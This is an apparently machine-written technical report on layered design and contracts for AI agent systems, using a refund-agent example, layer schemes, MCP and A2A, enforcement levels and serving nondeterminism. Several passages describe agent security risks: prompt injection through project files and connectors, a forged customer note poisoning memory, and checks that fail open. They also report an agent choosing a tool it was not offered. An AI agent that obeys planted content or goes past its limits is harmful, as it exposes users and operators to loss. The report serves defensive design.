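# Modular architectures for AI agent systems, and how hidden dependencies between layers break their guarantees

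## Layers, interfaces and guarantees, and what a learned component changes

An AI agent system is software in which a language model, a neural network trained to continue text, chooses actions and conventional program code, called the harness, carries them out. It works in a loop. The harness assembles a text containing the task, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model reads that text and produces more text, which may contain a proposed action, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending a message. The harness parses the proposal, checks it, executes it and adds the result to the record as text, and the model reads again. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time, cost or steps. A tool is any function that the model's output can cause the harness to run.

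Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, imagines an agent of this kind that monitors a fleet of electric vehicles. When an over-temperature alert comes in, the model drafts a hypothesis (recent fast charging and hot weather have unbalanced the battery cells) and proposes a simulation to test it. A gateway checks the call's parameters against a schema, a machine-readable description of the permitted fields and values, before running the simulation. If the predicted risk exceeds a set limit, a supervisor module authorises a reversible cut in power and raises a ticket. If any check fails, the system leaves the vehicle alone and passes the case to a human. Nowaczyk argues that reliability comes first of all from such an arrangement, and that even an excellent model behaves inconsistently without it. This argument can be right only if the boundaries between the parts hold.

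The parts usually form layers. Each layer uses the service of the part below it and offers a service to the part above, through interfaces that declare the inputs, outputs, formats and errors of a call. Published schemes differ on where to divide the layers, but they share a rationale much older than language models.

### Modules and the decisions they hide

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) addressed how to divide a system into modules, a question on which textbooks offered little guidance. He listed three benefits programmers hoped to gain from modules: separate groups could write them with little communication, one module could change drastically without changes to the others, and a reader could study the system one module at a time.

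Parnas's test case was a small indexing program. It takes a list of lines, forms every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. He thought most programmers would make one module for each processing step (input, shifting, sorting and output) and a controller to run them in sequence. The modules for the steps then all depend on the same tables in memory. He compared this with a design in which only one module depends on how the lines are stored, and the others get characters from it through function calls. A maintainer who wanted to pack the characters differently, or to stop keeping all the lines in main memory, would have to rewrite every module in the first design but only one in the second.

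Parnas called his criterion information hiding. The designer lists the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and gives each one to a module that hides it from the others. Someone can come to depend on anything an interface reveals. Parnas noticed that he had broken the rule himself. His shifting module guaranteed a particular order of the shifts, which no other module needed, and this ruled out a design that produces them already sorted.

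Parnas defined levels by the relation "uses". If that relation has no cycles, an engineer can remove the upper levels and still have a usable product. But he treated hierarchy and clean decomposition as independent properties, because a system can have perfect levels while its interfaces expose the decisions most likely to change. An agent system drawn as a stack of layers may therefore be hierarchical without being cleanly decomposed.

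### Contracts and grades of guarantee

When a module hides its workings, its callers rely on its contract, which consists of assumptions about the module's surroundings and guarantees that hold whenever those assumptions do. A contract lets people check a module and the programs that call it separately, even years apart and in different companies. For example, a square-root routine assumes that its input is not negative and guarantees a result whose square is within a stated error of that input. Someone checking the routine can ignore negative inputs, while someone checking a program that calls it can ignore the routine's code and only has to show that the program never passes it a negative number.

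Contracts also determine which component is at fault. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) illustrates this with a tax program in which one component computes gross income, another computes deductions and a third writes the return. Each component's output is either right or wrong for the input it received. If the deductions are wrong because the income figure was wrong, the income component has the bug. Fixing that bug should never make the whole program less correct, although it may expose another bug that the error had masked.

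Guarantees differ in strength. The strongest kind always holds as long as its assumptions do, as when a validator rejects every tool call that lacks a required field. A weaker kind holds with a stated probability, as when a classifier labels 99% of images from a certain population correctly. That figure assumes that inputs come from that population, so it no longer applies when they start to come from elsewhere. The weakest kind is best effort, where the component attempts the task with no stated probability of success.

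A layer can offer a stronger guarantee than the layer it rests on. IP, the protocol that carries packets of data across the Internet, works on best effort, while TCP, which runs on top of it, delivers messages complete and undamaged. *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (Spolsky, 2002) explains how by imagining a company that must send actors to Hollywood in perfect condition and in the right order, using unreliable cars. The company inspects every arrival, sends for an identical twin when an actor turns up damaged, and rearranges those who arrive out of order. This method requires a way to detect failure and a replacement to send. With a language model, the harness can easily get a replacement by calling the model again. Detecting failure is the hard part, and a retry helps only where some check can distinguish a bad answer from a good one.

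### Two classical warnings

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) asked which layer should be responsible for a given function. Their main example is a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. The disk on A may return wrong data, software may garble a block while moving it between buffers, a processor or its memory may make an error, the network may lose or alter a packet, and either machine may crash halfway. A perfectly reliable network would remove only one of these five threats. The copying program would still have to read the finished file back from B's disk, compute a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and compare it with the checksum of the original. That check would also catch the network's errors. Some functions can therefore be completed only with the knowledge of the application at the endpoints, and a lower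 layer's version of them can at best improve performance.

If a network drops one packet in a hundred, with each loss independent of the others, a file of $n$ packets arrives whole with probability $0.99^n$, which is about 37% for 100 packets and below 1% for 500. A program that resent the whole 500-packet file after every failure would need about 150 attempts on average, so some repair in the lower layers is well worth having. Saltzer and colleagues therefore call their argument a guideline rather than an absolute rule. How it applies also depends on what the endpoints are. Two people on a live call are better off with a damaged packet than a late one, because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat the sentence. Accuracy matters more for a stored voice message, because it can be delayed and its listener can't ask the speaker to repeat anything.

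One of their smaller examples applies to agents almost unchanged. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet, confirmed the delivery of each message to the target machine. This was of little use to applications, which needed confirmation that the machine had acted on the message. A harness that marks a step as done because the tool returned without an error relies on the same sort of delivery confirmation.

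Spolsky warned that problems in a lower layer can affect its callers despite the interface. When a hub is overloaded, for example, only some IP packets get through, and TCP still works, but everything becomes very slow. He stated the general law in Joel on Software: "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." An abstraction here is a simplified view of a layer that lets callers ignore how the layer works. Four days later, a blogger objected in *Leaky Abstractions* (2002) that an abstraction is an idea, like a specification, and cannot fail. The blogger argued that either the implementation does not conform to the abstraction or the programmer picked the wrong one.

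The objection is a good one. TCP guarantees the content of the data but not how fast it arrives. A program that breaks when the connection is slow was relying on speed that the contract didn't promise, and it passed its tests because the test network happened to be fast. Whether one calls that a leak or a poor choice of abstraction, the program depended on an assumption that nobody had written down.

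### What changes when a component is learned

To write a contract for a component, someone must be able to state what it should do. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on examples, and people turn to training when they cannot write the rule themselves. Kästner and colleagues illustrate this with a photo-captioning system that Besmira Nushi and others analysed in 2017. It consists of three models. A detector scores 1,000 objects on whether they appear in the image. A language model composes 500 plausible sentences from the detected words, without access to the image. A ranker takes the image and the sentences and picks one sentence. The interfaces are clean, and three separate teams could build the parts.

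For one photograph, the system produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had reported a blender where there was none, though with low confidence. The language model had formed an odd sentence, but placed it only 108th among its 500. The ranker then chose that sentence. In the tax program, an engineer could find the faulty component by comparing each output with its input. Here, no rule fixes the correct output for a given input, so an engineer can't definitely attribute the error to one component.

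The system captioned another photograph "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", although the photograph contained no computer. The investigators corrected the detector's output by hand, deleting the computer and setting the confidence of every object present to 1.0. This made the caption worse: it now described a person wearing glasses and holding the bear, although the detector had never reported a person. Kästner and colleagues guess that the corrected scores gave more weight to "glasses", and that the language model assigned a higher probability to glasses on a person than on a teddy bear.

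A learned model has a measured accuracy instead of a specification, and accuracies do not combine the way correctness does. If a captioning system's detector is right 95% of the time and its ranker 90%, those two figures are not enough to calculate the accuracy of the captions. That also depends on which inputs each component gets wrong and whether a later model has learned to compensate for the errors.

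Kästner and colleagues also argue that engineers have lived with weak specifications for decades. Most software libraries come with informal documentation that covers part of their behaviour and omits side effects or resource use. In the early 1990s, telephone companies found that features which worked alone could clash when combined. For example, call forwarding and call waiting are both designed to handle a call that arrives on a busy line. Engineers kept dividing systems into parts anyway, because nobody can think about all of a large system at once, and this mostly worked. They learned to test the assembled system as well as its parts. They isolated components from each other, as Android does when it keeps apps out of one another's files. They also set default rules for conflicts they could not foresee, so that when several parts of a self-driving car output different speeds, the car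 takes the lowest.

It is less clear how much this should reassure someone building an agent. The essay acknowledges that with a conventional component, engineers can in principle write the missing specification when a dispute arises and then decide which side has to change. But human judges may disagree about what counts as a correct caption. The essay's other reassurance is that learned components are already largely isolated and exchange only limited messages. This is true of a detector that outputs a list of scores, but much less true of an agent, where instructions, tool results and notes from many sources are combined in one text. *Beyond Monolithic Models* (Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola, 2026) makes a related criticism of current frameworks for chaining model calls, which split the work into steps but usually leave the rules for those steps in prompt templates and ad-hoc checks, where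 changes are hard to validate.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) draws on experience running such systems at Google to state the rule "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In a model with input features $x_1, \dots, x_n$, if the distribution of $x_1$ shifts, the weights on the other $n-1$ features may all change when the model is next trained. Adding or removing a feature can have the same effect. The paper extends the rule to learning settings, data selection and nearly every other adjustment, including improvements. A model trained on a badly calibrated signal has probably adapted to the error, so silently correcting the signal can make the model's predictions worse.

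Taken literally, the rule is too strong, and the paper doesn't measure how often or how far such changes spread. It does support a weaker rule, that an engineer should not assume a change stays local until a test has shown it. Part of the mechanism also applies only to retraining, because editing an agent's prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged. But the model computes its output from all the text it reads, so a new sentence in one part of the prompt can change the response to an old sentence in another.

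Schuler and colleagues propose containing such changes with checkpoints between the learned parts. Each checkpoint has a versioned set of constraints, and its contract can include statistical properties, such as a limit on the gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. Such a probabilistic contract seems the most natural form for a learned component. They support the proposal with a worked scenario about an office assistant, but do not yet have measurements. They also concede that a checkpoint makes the declared interface checkable but does not guarantee all the reasoning that follows.

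### Three kinds of hidden dependency

A hidden dependency is a path, not declared in any interface, by which a change in one component alters another. Sculley and colleagues describe a common case in which a model writes its predictions to a log and engineers on another project start using the log as input to their own system. Every change to the model then also changes that system, which the model's owners may not know about.

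This report divides hidden dependencies into shared state, unstated assumptions and common causes, because an engineer has to look in a different place for each. The categories are the report's own, and some cases fit more than one.

Shared state is anything that two components both read or write without either interface mentioning the other's access. Kästner and colleagues give the example of two plugins for the blogging software WordPress. One replaces the code `[:weather:]` in a post with a weather report, and the other turns `:]` into a smiling face. Each works alone, but if both are active and the smiley plugin runs first, it replaces the end of the weather code and leaves a broken fragment in the post. Better documentation of either plugin would not have prevented this, because plugins that each assume an untouched post can't be used together, and the author of a plugin that allows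 for arbitrary earlier edits can guarantee almost nothing about the blogger's text. The solution is a rule, set outside both plugins, about which plugin may edit what and in which order.

An unstated assumption is a condition that a component needs but no contract records. Saltzer and colleagues describe an M.I.T. network in which gateway computers linked several local networks, and a checksum protected each packet on every hop from one gateway to the next. Application programmers knew about the checksum and assumed the network was reliable. They did not realise that the checksum, though it worked as designed, left data unprotected in a gateway's memory. One gateway then developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. Many of an operating system's source files passed through it repeatedly, and their owners had to correct the damaged ones by hand from old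 listings.

A common cause is one factor that makes several components fail together. Suppose a traveller sets two alarm clocks. If each fails on one night in a hundred, independently of the other, both fail on one night in ten thousand. If both run on mains power and every failure is a power cut, both fail on one night in a hundred, so the second clock adds nothing. No signal passes between the clocks, so the link would appear only in a record of when they failed, not in a study of their interfaces. Sculley and colleagues describe a similar problem in ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models. An ensemble often works well because its members make unrelated errors, so improving one member can make the whole less accurate if that member's remaining errors coincide more closely with the others'. The same arithmetic applies to an agent system in which one copy of a language model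 writes an answer and another copy checks it.

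## How agent systems are divided into layers and what each layer can promise

An online shop runs a customer-service agent that may refund up to $100 on an order and must pass any larger claim to a human. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, and then asks a question, proposes a refund or hands the case over. How the system is divided determines which part can guarantee the $100 limit. Published schemes divide agent systems differently because their designers had different goals.

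### Model and harness

The plainest scheme has only two parts, the model and the harness. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, puts the loop that connects them into symbols. In a simplified notation, one turn of the loop is:

$$p \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid o, m)$$

$$a = V(p)$$

$$(E', M') = F(E, M, a)$$

In the refund agent, $o$ is the customer's latest message, $m$ is what the harness retrieves about the order, and $p$ is the action that the model $\pi$ proposes, such as a refund of $80. The verifiers $V$ turn the proposal into an approved action $a$. The last step, $F$, carries out $a$, changing the environment $E$ (the money has moved) and the memory $M$ (which now records the refund). The symbol $\sim$, which occurs only once, means that the model draws its proposal from a probability distribution, so the same message and order history can lead to different proposals. The equals signs mark steps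 that ordinary code can carry out.

This scheme separates the learned component from ordinary code, but not strictly, because Xu's verifiers include critics, and a critic may be a language model. If a second model approves the refunds, validation is also probabilistic.

The two-part scheme also leaves nearly all the code on one side. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that classed about 1.6% of the codebase as AI decision logic and the other 98.4% as harness. The codebase doesn't contain the model's weights, so these figures measure each part's share of the code, not its influence on the agent's behavior. But they suggest how much an engineer still has to divide up after separating off the model.

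### Six layers modelled on a computer

Lin and colleagues divide an agent system into six layers, following those of a conventional computer. From the bottom, they are physical execution (the chips that do the arithmetic), inference serving (loading the weights and scheduling requests), context management (choosing and compressing what the model reads), the semantic interface (descriptions of tools and memory), orchestration (planning, permissions and recovery from failure) and the application. They compare these, in order, with a computer's hardware, its processor design and caches, virtual memory, system calls, operating system and user programs. The model has no layer of its own, and its weights belong to the inference serving layer.

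The comparison is attractive because of the instruction set, the fixed list of operations that a processor offers to software. Intel has redesigned its processors many times, and programs from four decades ago still run on them because the instruction set kept its meaning. Lin and colleagues want the same for agents, so that a new model does not break the orchestration above it. They acknowledge that agents differ in an important way, because an instruction has an exact meaning while a prompt may work differently with each version of a model.

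They write a contract for each of the five boundaries:

- **Chips and serving.** The serving layer submits tokens, the short units of text that a model reads and writes, and gets back a score for every possible next token. The arithmetic never falls below a configured precision.
- **Serving and context management.** The key-value cache holds intermediate results for text the model has already read. No block of it that the current step needs may disappear.
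- **Context management and the semantic interface.** Every item comes with a version stamp and the time of retrieval. A caller who repeats a request within the item's lifetime gets the same version stamp.
- **The semantic interface and orchestration.** The interface rejects any tool call that lacks a valid credential for that operation, and auditors can trace every side effect.
- **Orchestration and the application.** Each task leaves an audit trail, and each side effect has a logged compensating action that runs if the task fails.

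Code can provide all five guarantees, but none of them covers what the model writes. The contract closest to the model extends only as far as the scores for the next token. All of these contracts can still hold when a customer demands $400 and the scores favour a $400 refund. Lin and colleagues accept that engineers need statistical bounds for a component like the model. They list measures such as retrieval recall and task completion rate but set no levels for them.

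The contract on compensating actions also holds only if every tool has some way of undoing its effects, an assumption the contract does not list. The shop can try to reverse a mistaken refund by charging the customer again, but it cannot unsend an email.

Lin and colleagues also divide the whole stack into two planes. The probabilistic execution plane is the model's own computation. The deterministic control plane consists of the scheduler, permission checks, logs and recovery code, which make the same decisions given the same inputs and policies. This division is meant to settle a dispute over whether a language model resembles a processor or the kernel of an operating system. On their view, the model does the computing, as a processor does, and the control plane does the kernel's job of deciding what may run. The model should never cause a side effect directly. It has to submit a request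 for control code to approve or reject, just as a user program has to go through the kernel to open a file.

This is the most useful part of the scheme for the refund limit, because it identifies a place where a rule can hold whatever the model writes. But the planes are less separate than their names suggest. In the paper's example, Claude Code receives the request "refactor this function", and the paper says deterministic code checks the directory, loads the project's notes, splits the request into subtasks and asks for approval before writing to files. Splitting up a plain English request is normally work for the model, and the paper's table lists agent reasoning under the probabilistic plane. If the model chooses the subtasks, what the control code does still depends on the model's unpredictable output, even though the code itself is deterministic.

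The layers have a similar problem. Each should interact only with its neighbours, but the stack diagram connects the control plane directly to the cache and the chips, and none of the five contracts covers those connections. These shortcuts may be worthwhile, since designing layers together can improve performance. Lin and colleagues call their boundaries a proposal that others will refine. They report no experiments, so the paper offers no evidence that an engineer could replace one layer of a system built to these contracts without disrupting the others.

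### Seven layers for placing defences

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) instead divides agents into layers to help defend them against attack. It puts two points of attack in separate layers only if both a defender watching one cannot detect an attack on the other without extra instruments and the controls that work at one do not apply at the other. This gives seven layers: foundation (the trained weights), cognitive (reasoning and plans during a run), memory, tool execution, coordination between agents, ecosystem (installed packages, models and tool servers) and governance (logs and accountability).

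The foundation and cognitive layers run on the same neural network, so engineers could not build them separately. Chu treats them as separate layers because they need different defences. A checker that inspects plans cannot detect a string of characters an attacker has optimised against the weights, and training the weights to resist such strings does not help against a false premise that enters the plan while the agent is running.

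Chu illustrates the benefit with two real incidents. A connector for the email service Postmark leaked messages by blind copy, and a project file could make GitHub Copilot run an attacker's code. Both fall under insecure plugins in a widely used industry list of risks. But Chu assigns the Postmark case to the ecosystem layer, where the remedy is to verify software before installing it, and the Copilot case to the tool execution layer, where the remedy is to isolate what tools return.

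Chu also lists the assumptions behind each layer. The memory layer depends on retrieved content being reliable, the tool layer on results being facts about the world, and governance on logs reflecting the agent's intentions. Writing down these unstated parts of each layer's contract lets an engineer check them one at a time. Suppose a customer falsely writes "your manager has approved $400" and the refund agent saves this as a note. A later session retrieves the note exactly as stored. The memory layer has worked as designed, but the model's input now contains a false statement that looks like part of the shop's records.

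Chu also gives a formal result. Let $\mathcal{R}_i$ be the data in which attacks on layer $i$ appear, and suppose that $\mathcal{R}_i$ and $\mathcal{R}_j$ do not overlap. If a defence reads only $\mathcal{R}_i$ and an attack changes only $\mathcal{R}_j$, the defence receives the same input with or without the attack, so the attack cannot change the chance of an alarm. The proof is sound, but it assumes almost all of its conclusion. It requires that the data not overlap, whereas in an agent the retrieved notes, tool results and messages from other agents all become text in one prompt, so a filter that reads the whole prompt also reads any forged note in it.

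Chu answers that most deployed defences read only one kind of data, and that a filter spanning several layers is a combination of defences. The result is then a warning about narrow checks, such as a program that inspects only the amount of a refund and so misses a forged order record. It is also unclear whether another person would draw the same boundaries, because Chu sorted the 116 papers into the seven layers without a second person doing the same for comparison.

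### What the two main protocols specify

Where a boundary runs between organisations, the two sides have to agree on a protocol. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-layer scheme: protocols at the bottom, the systems that run agents in the middle, and the services agents provide at the top. Two protocols matter most in this scheme.

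The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. The owner of a tool runs a server that publishes a description of the tool, its parameters and the format of its results. A client in the agent's host program fetches the description, and the model's output triggers each call, which the client sends in a common message format. Because the protocol is shared, each agent and each tool needs only one implementation, so connecting 10 agents to 50 tools takes 60 implementations instead of 500 separate adapters, one for each pair.

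Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, lets one agent give work to another. An agent publishes an "Agent Card" describing its abilities. Another agent can then send it a task, track the task's progress and collect the results, perhaps hours later. The agent doing the work doesn't have to reveal its plans, tools or prompts. If a parcel goes missing, the shop's agent could ask the courier's agent to investigate without either company opening its systems to the other.

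Both protocols specify how to make a request, but not whether anyone should make it. As Xiong and colleagues point out, an MCP description can specify what a tool does and how to call it, but does not guarantee that a particular call is authorised, safe in its context or in line with the organisation's policy. The program that hosts the agent must check these things. For example, a tool's description may state that a refund must not exceed 100, but this limit has no effect until some program rejects larger amounts. The description also cannot guarantee that the tool behaves as described. Lin and colleagues contrast tools with the system calls of an operating system, which have precise meanings and error codes, and note that a tool may return a plausible but wrong result.

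A2A's opacity causes a different problem. If the courier's agent reports that it delivered the parcel, the shop's agent cannot see whether the courier's agent consulted a signature, a GPS record or nothing. Xiong and colleagues conclude that production use will need fuller records than the protocol guarantees. Their open questions include how to validate Agent Cards at scale and how to diagnose a failure that the task's state does not explain.

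It is unclear which layer A2A belongs to. Lin and colleagues put it beside MCP in the semantic interface when they define their layers, but one layer higher when they review the literature. To the requesting agent, another agent is like a slow and unpredictable tool, so it is simpler to treat both protocols as part of the boundary between harness and tools.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) argues that agents shift attention at interfaces from protocols to contracts. A protocol is not enough for the refund agent, because the shop can follow MCP perfectly and still have no guarantee about how much money it will pay out.

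### A working stack of five layers

This report divides an agent system into five layers: serving, model, context and memory, harness, and tools with their execution environment. These are enough to trace how a change in one part of the system breaks a guarantee in another. The execution environment is the machine, network and credentials that tool calls use. Serving and model are separate layers because the same weights can behave differently on different servers. Context and memory are separate from the rest of the harness because they determine what the model reads on each call, up to a length limit called the context window. The table below omits Chu's ecosystem and governance layers because installed software and logging affect all five layers.

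| Layer | What goes in | What comes out | Strongest guarantee available | Assumption it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving | Tokens, a model version and settings for the random draw | The next tokens | Identical requests get identical replies | Weights, software and hardware stay the same, and other users' requests do not affect the arithmetic |
| Model | The text in the context window | More text, perhaps with a proposed action | A success rate on test tasks, with a margin of error | Real tasks resemble the test tasks, and the model and prompt stay as tested |
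| Context and memory | Instructions, history, stored notes and tool results | The text for the next call | Stored items come back word for word, with their version and date | Every change goes through the store, and no summary has replaced the item |
| Harness | The model's text and the rules written in code | A tool call, a refusal, a handover to a human or a final answer | No call that fails a coded check goes ahead, and the loop stops at its limit | Every route to a tool passes through the check, and the check refuses when it cannot decide |
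| Tools and execution environment | An approved call and the credentials for it | A result and a change in the outside world | An action for which the agent has no credential and no route cannot happen | No other credential or route permits the same action |

The model's guarantees can be at most probabilistic. The other four layers can offer guarantees that always hold under their assumptions, but these cover less than a user would want. For example, the memory can guarantee that it returns a note word for word, but not that it returns the right note. The harness can block a refund that is too large, but it can't determine whether a small one is deserved.

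The table also makes the system look more like a stack than it is. The harness calls all the other layers, so tools do not sit above it as an application sits above an operating system. Information also travels in a loop. A tool's result enters the context, the model reads it, and the model's next proposal determines which tool the harness calls. An unexpected result can therefore reach every layer within one turn of the loop.

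### Three levels of assurance

The shop can place its refund rule in several of these layers, and the choice determines how reliably the rule holds. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied such choices in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*. They looked at call sites, the places where a program builds a request, calls a model and acts on the reply. No code determines the model's answer, so they argue that the surrounding program has to supply the contract, with conditions before the call, instructions in the request and checks on the reply. They grade each constraint by how strongly the program enforces it.

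A prompt-only constraint is an instruction to the model that the program never checks. The shop's prompt contains the sentence "Never refund more than $100 on an order", and the limit holds only as often as the model obeys. If the model disobeys in one conversation in a thousand and the agent handles 2,000 conversations a day, the shop should expect about two breaches a day. A rate measured on ordinary conversations also doesn't predict how often the model will disobey when a customer keeps inventing new stories until one works.

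With a code-checked constraint, the program tests the value and rejects or repairs a violation. Here the harness reads the amount of each proposed refund and refuses anything above $100. Weng and colleagues write that such a constraint fails only through a bug in the check, but there are many possible bugs. If the agent issues refunds $r_1, \dots, r_k$ on one order, the shop's rule is

$$r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_k \le 100,$$

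while a check on each call enforces only $r_i \le 100$ for every $i$. Two refunds of $60 both pass. If the harness adds up earlier refunds first, two calls that arrive at the same moment may both find a total of zero. If the lookup of earlier refunds fails and the code reads the failure as zero, the limit disappears whenever the database is down. The programmer may also have added the check to web chat and forgotten email.

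A capability-bound constraint is one that the agent has no means of violating, for example because the program doesn't give the model the tool it would need. In the simplest version, a shop gives its agent only a form for requesting refunds from a human, but then the agent cannot make small refunds either. To allow those, the shop could give the agent a payment credential that draws on a separate balance of $100 for each order. The agent then cannot pay out more than the balance, however badly the harness fails. Someone still has to write the code that keeps the balance, but the check now runs in the payment service, where neither the model's output nor a bug in the harness can alter it.

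Weng and colleagues write that a capability-bound constraint does not fail at all. This is true only if the agent has no other way to reach the money, which depends on how well the execution environment isolates the agent from other credentials.

All three levels concern the amount of a refund. Comparing numbers cannot establish whether the vase really arrived broken, and the shop has delegated that judgement to the model. With a firm limit, the shop loses at most $100 per order, even if the agent approves every false claim.

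### What programs enforce in practice

Weng and colleagues examined 40 open-source agents, each with more than 5,000 GitHub stars, to find out how common each level is. The sample included the coding agents Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, as well as agents for research, web browsing and finance, but excluded plain chatbots and toolkits that contain no agent. In 13.4 million lines of code, the researchers inspected 1,226 candidate locations and confirmed 496 call sites.

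A missing check leaves no trace in a program's code, so the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, in four separate roles. The first instance read the code and described what each call site had to achieve, but not how the code did it. The second saw only this description and derived the contract that the call site ought to have. The third saw only the code and extracted the constraints it contained. The fourth compared the derived contract with the extracted constraints. Three of the researchers reviewed every step, in full or on a sample, and made 17,428 judgements. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement.

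Of the 5,017 constraints in the programs, 70.5% were code-checked, 7.6% were capability-bound and about 22% were prompt-only. The proportions depended heavily on the stage of the call. Code checked 97% of the constraints on replies, but 67% of the constraints in the request were prompt-only. No code can check some of these, such as an instruction to reason carefully. But 268 of the prompt-only constraints concerned only the form of the text, which a program can always check. For example, TradingAgents, a financial agent, prompts its model for at most eight market indicators with exact names, but checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

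Developers do not seem to protect a call site more strongly when its output matters more. Weng and colleagues found that 48% of model outputs either decide which operations run or run as code themselves, and that in 73% of these cases no person sees the output. At call sites with such outputs, 20.5% of constraints were prompt-only and 6.7% were capability-bound, compared with 22.1% and 9.8% elsewhere. Developers thus relied on prompts almost as much where an error would cause an action as elsewhere, and they withheld capabilities slightly less often. These figures also suggest that Lin and colleagues' two planes are not neatly separate, since model output so often determines what the control code does next.

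Many of the checks were also wrong. The programs had checks both before and after the call at 82% of call sites, but only 26 of the 492 comparable sites (5.3%) satisfied their whole expected contract. Across all sites, the programs did not fully meet 63% of the expected constraints. Most often, the code checked the right property but only for some values or on some paths. For example, the research assistant STORM asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and requests either "Yes." or "No." with a reason. The program rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so it approves the topic if the model replies with a lower-case "no" or refuses to answer. An optional safety check in Gemini CLI allows a tool call if the model's reply is empty, if the code cannot parse it or if the request fails.

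Developers usually did not use the strongest level, even where the expected contract called for it. Of the constraints that should have been enforced by leaving a capability out of the system, only 25% were, while 40% had a code check instead and 8% had only a sentence in the prompt.

The 5.3% figure reflects a strict standard, because a call site fails if it misses a single constraint. The median site satisfied a third of its expected contract. A language model reconstructed that contract under the authors' supervision. High agreement between reviewers shows that they applied the same standard, but the maintainers of these programs might not accept it. The model instance that wrote the descriptions had also seen the code and could have carried the code's omissions into them. Reviewers flagged 48 descriptions as not neutral, but leaving those out changed the share of unmet constraints by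 less than one percentage point.

Running the programs gives better evidence that some of the gaps matter. The researchers screened 1,697 gaps and ruled out 1,407 as security threats, for example because a later check stopped the bad value or because the only effect was a failed run or poorer work. For 114 of the rest, the missing constraint would have blocked or narrowed a path to harm. These 114 gaps involved 60 distinct mechanisms, 38 of which produced the harmful behaviour in tests. Some needed no attacker. For example, in all five runs, JARVIS, a general-purpose assistant, picked a tool that the program had not offered, because the model made up identifiers that happened to exist in the full catalogue. Patches of 1 to 366 lines stopped the original failure in all 38 cases and blocked every variant in 23 of them.

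These tests used one substitute model, DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash, so they show that a failure can happen, but not how often it happens with the model each agent normally uses. Of the 22 mechanisms that never produced the harmful behaviour, 15 stayed harmless because the model or a safety filter in the serving layer refused, although the programs themselves would have let the bad value through. Developers who rely on such refusals are making an assumption that no contract records, and changing the model can break it even if their code stays the same.

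## Model serving: when the same request gives a different answer

On most servers, other users' requests affect the arithmetic behind a reply, so identical requests can get different replies. On these servers, the shop cannot reliably replay a disputed refund to test whether a different instruction would have changed the agent's decision.

### One request through the serving layer

Suppose the refund agent's harness sends the model 6,000 tokens, made up of the shop's instructions, an order record and a customer's message about a broken vase. A router first picks a server, and a large provider's servers may differ. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes running Claude models on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, with some servers configured for especially long prompts.

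The server's scheduler then puts the request into a batch with others, because a chip produces far more text per second when it works on many requests at once. In the first stage, prefill, the server processes the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results in the key-value cache. In the second stage, decode, it writes the reply one token at a time. Requests join and leave the batch between steps, so the agent's request may share one step with three others and the next with thirty. The scheduler may also cut a long prompt into chunks. If the cache already holds results for the start of the prompt, as it might for instructions the shop sends with every conversation, the server reuses them and computes only the rest.

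A model's computation runs in kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two matrices. The last kernels produce a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A sampler converts these scores into probabilities and picks a token. At a temperature setting of zero, it always picks the token with the highest score, while at higher settings it picks at random, favouring more probable tokens.

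Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises that the same model and input will give the same output, even at temperature zero, though callers tend to assume it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI lets callers fix the random draws with a number called a seed and returns a "system fingerprint" that helps them notice changes on its servers, but promises only "mostly consistent" results. Anthropic says it aims to give users equally good responses whichever hardware serves them.

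### How other users' requests change the arithmetic

Computers store most fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Every addition rounds its result, so the order of the additions matters. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example with three numbers:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0$$

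$$0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the first line, the 0.1 disappears as soon as the computer adds it to a number so much larger.

This rounding can make replies vary because the order in which a language model's kernels add numbers depends on the size of the batch. Many engineers attribute the variation to rounding together with the many cores of a graphics chip, which finish their work in an unpredictable order and might therefore add their results in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, found this explanation incomplete. A graphics chip that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gets the same result each time, down to the last bit, and when a language model produces text, the order of addition normally doesn't depend on which cores finish first.

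*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens with a kernel that adds up rows of four numbers on two cores. If the batch contains a single row $a, b, c, d$, the kernel gives half of it to each core so that neither is idle, and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If the batch contains four rows, there is enough work to give each core whole rows, and the kernel computes $((a+b)+c)+d$. If the row is 1000, 4, 4, 4 and the chip rounds each sum to three significant digits, the first method gives 1010 and the second gives 1000, while the exact sum is 1012. Real chips use binary numbers and usually keep more digits when adding, so the relative differences are smaller, but a model carries out a huge number of such sums for every token.

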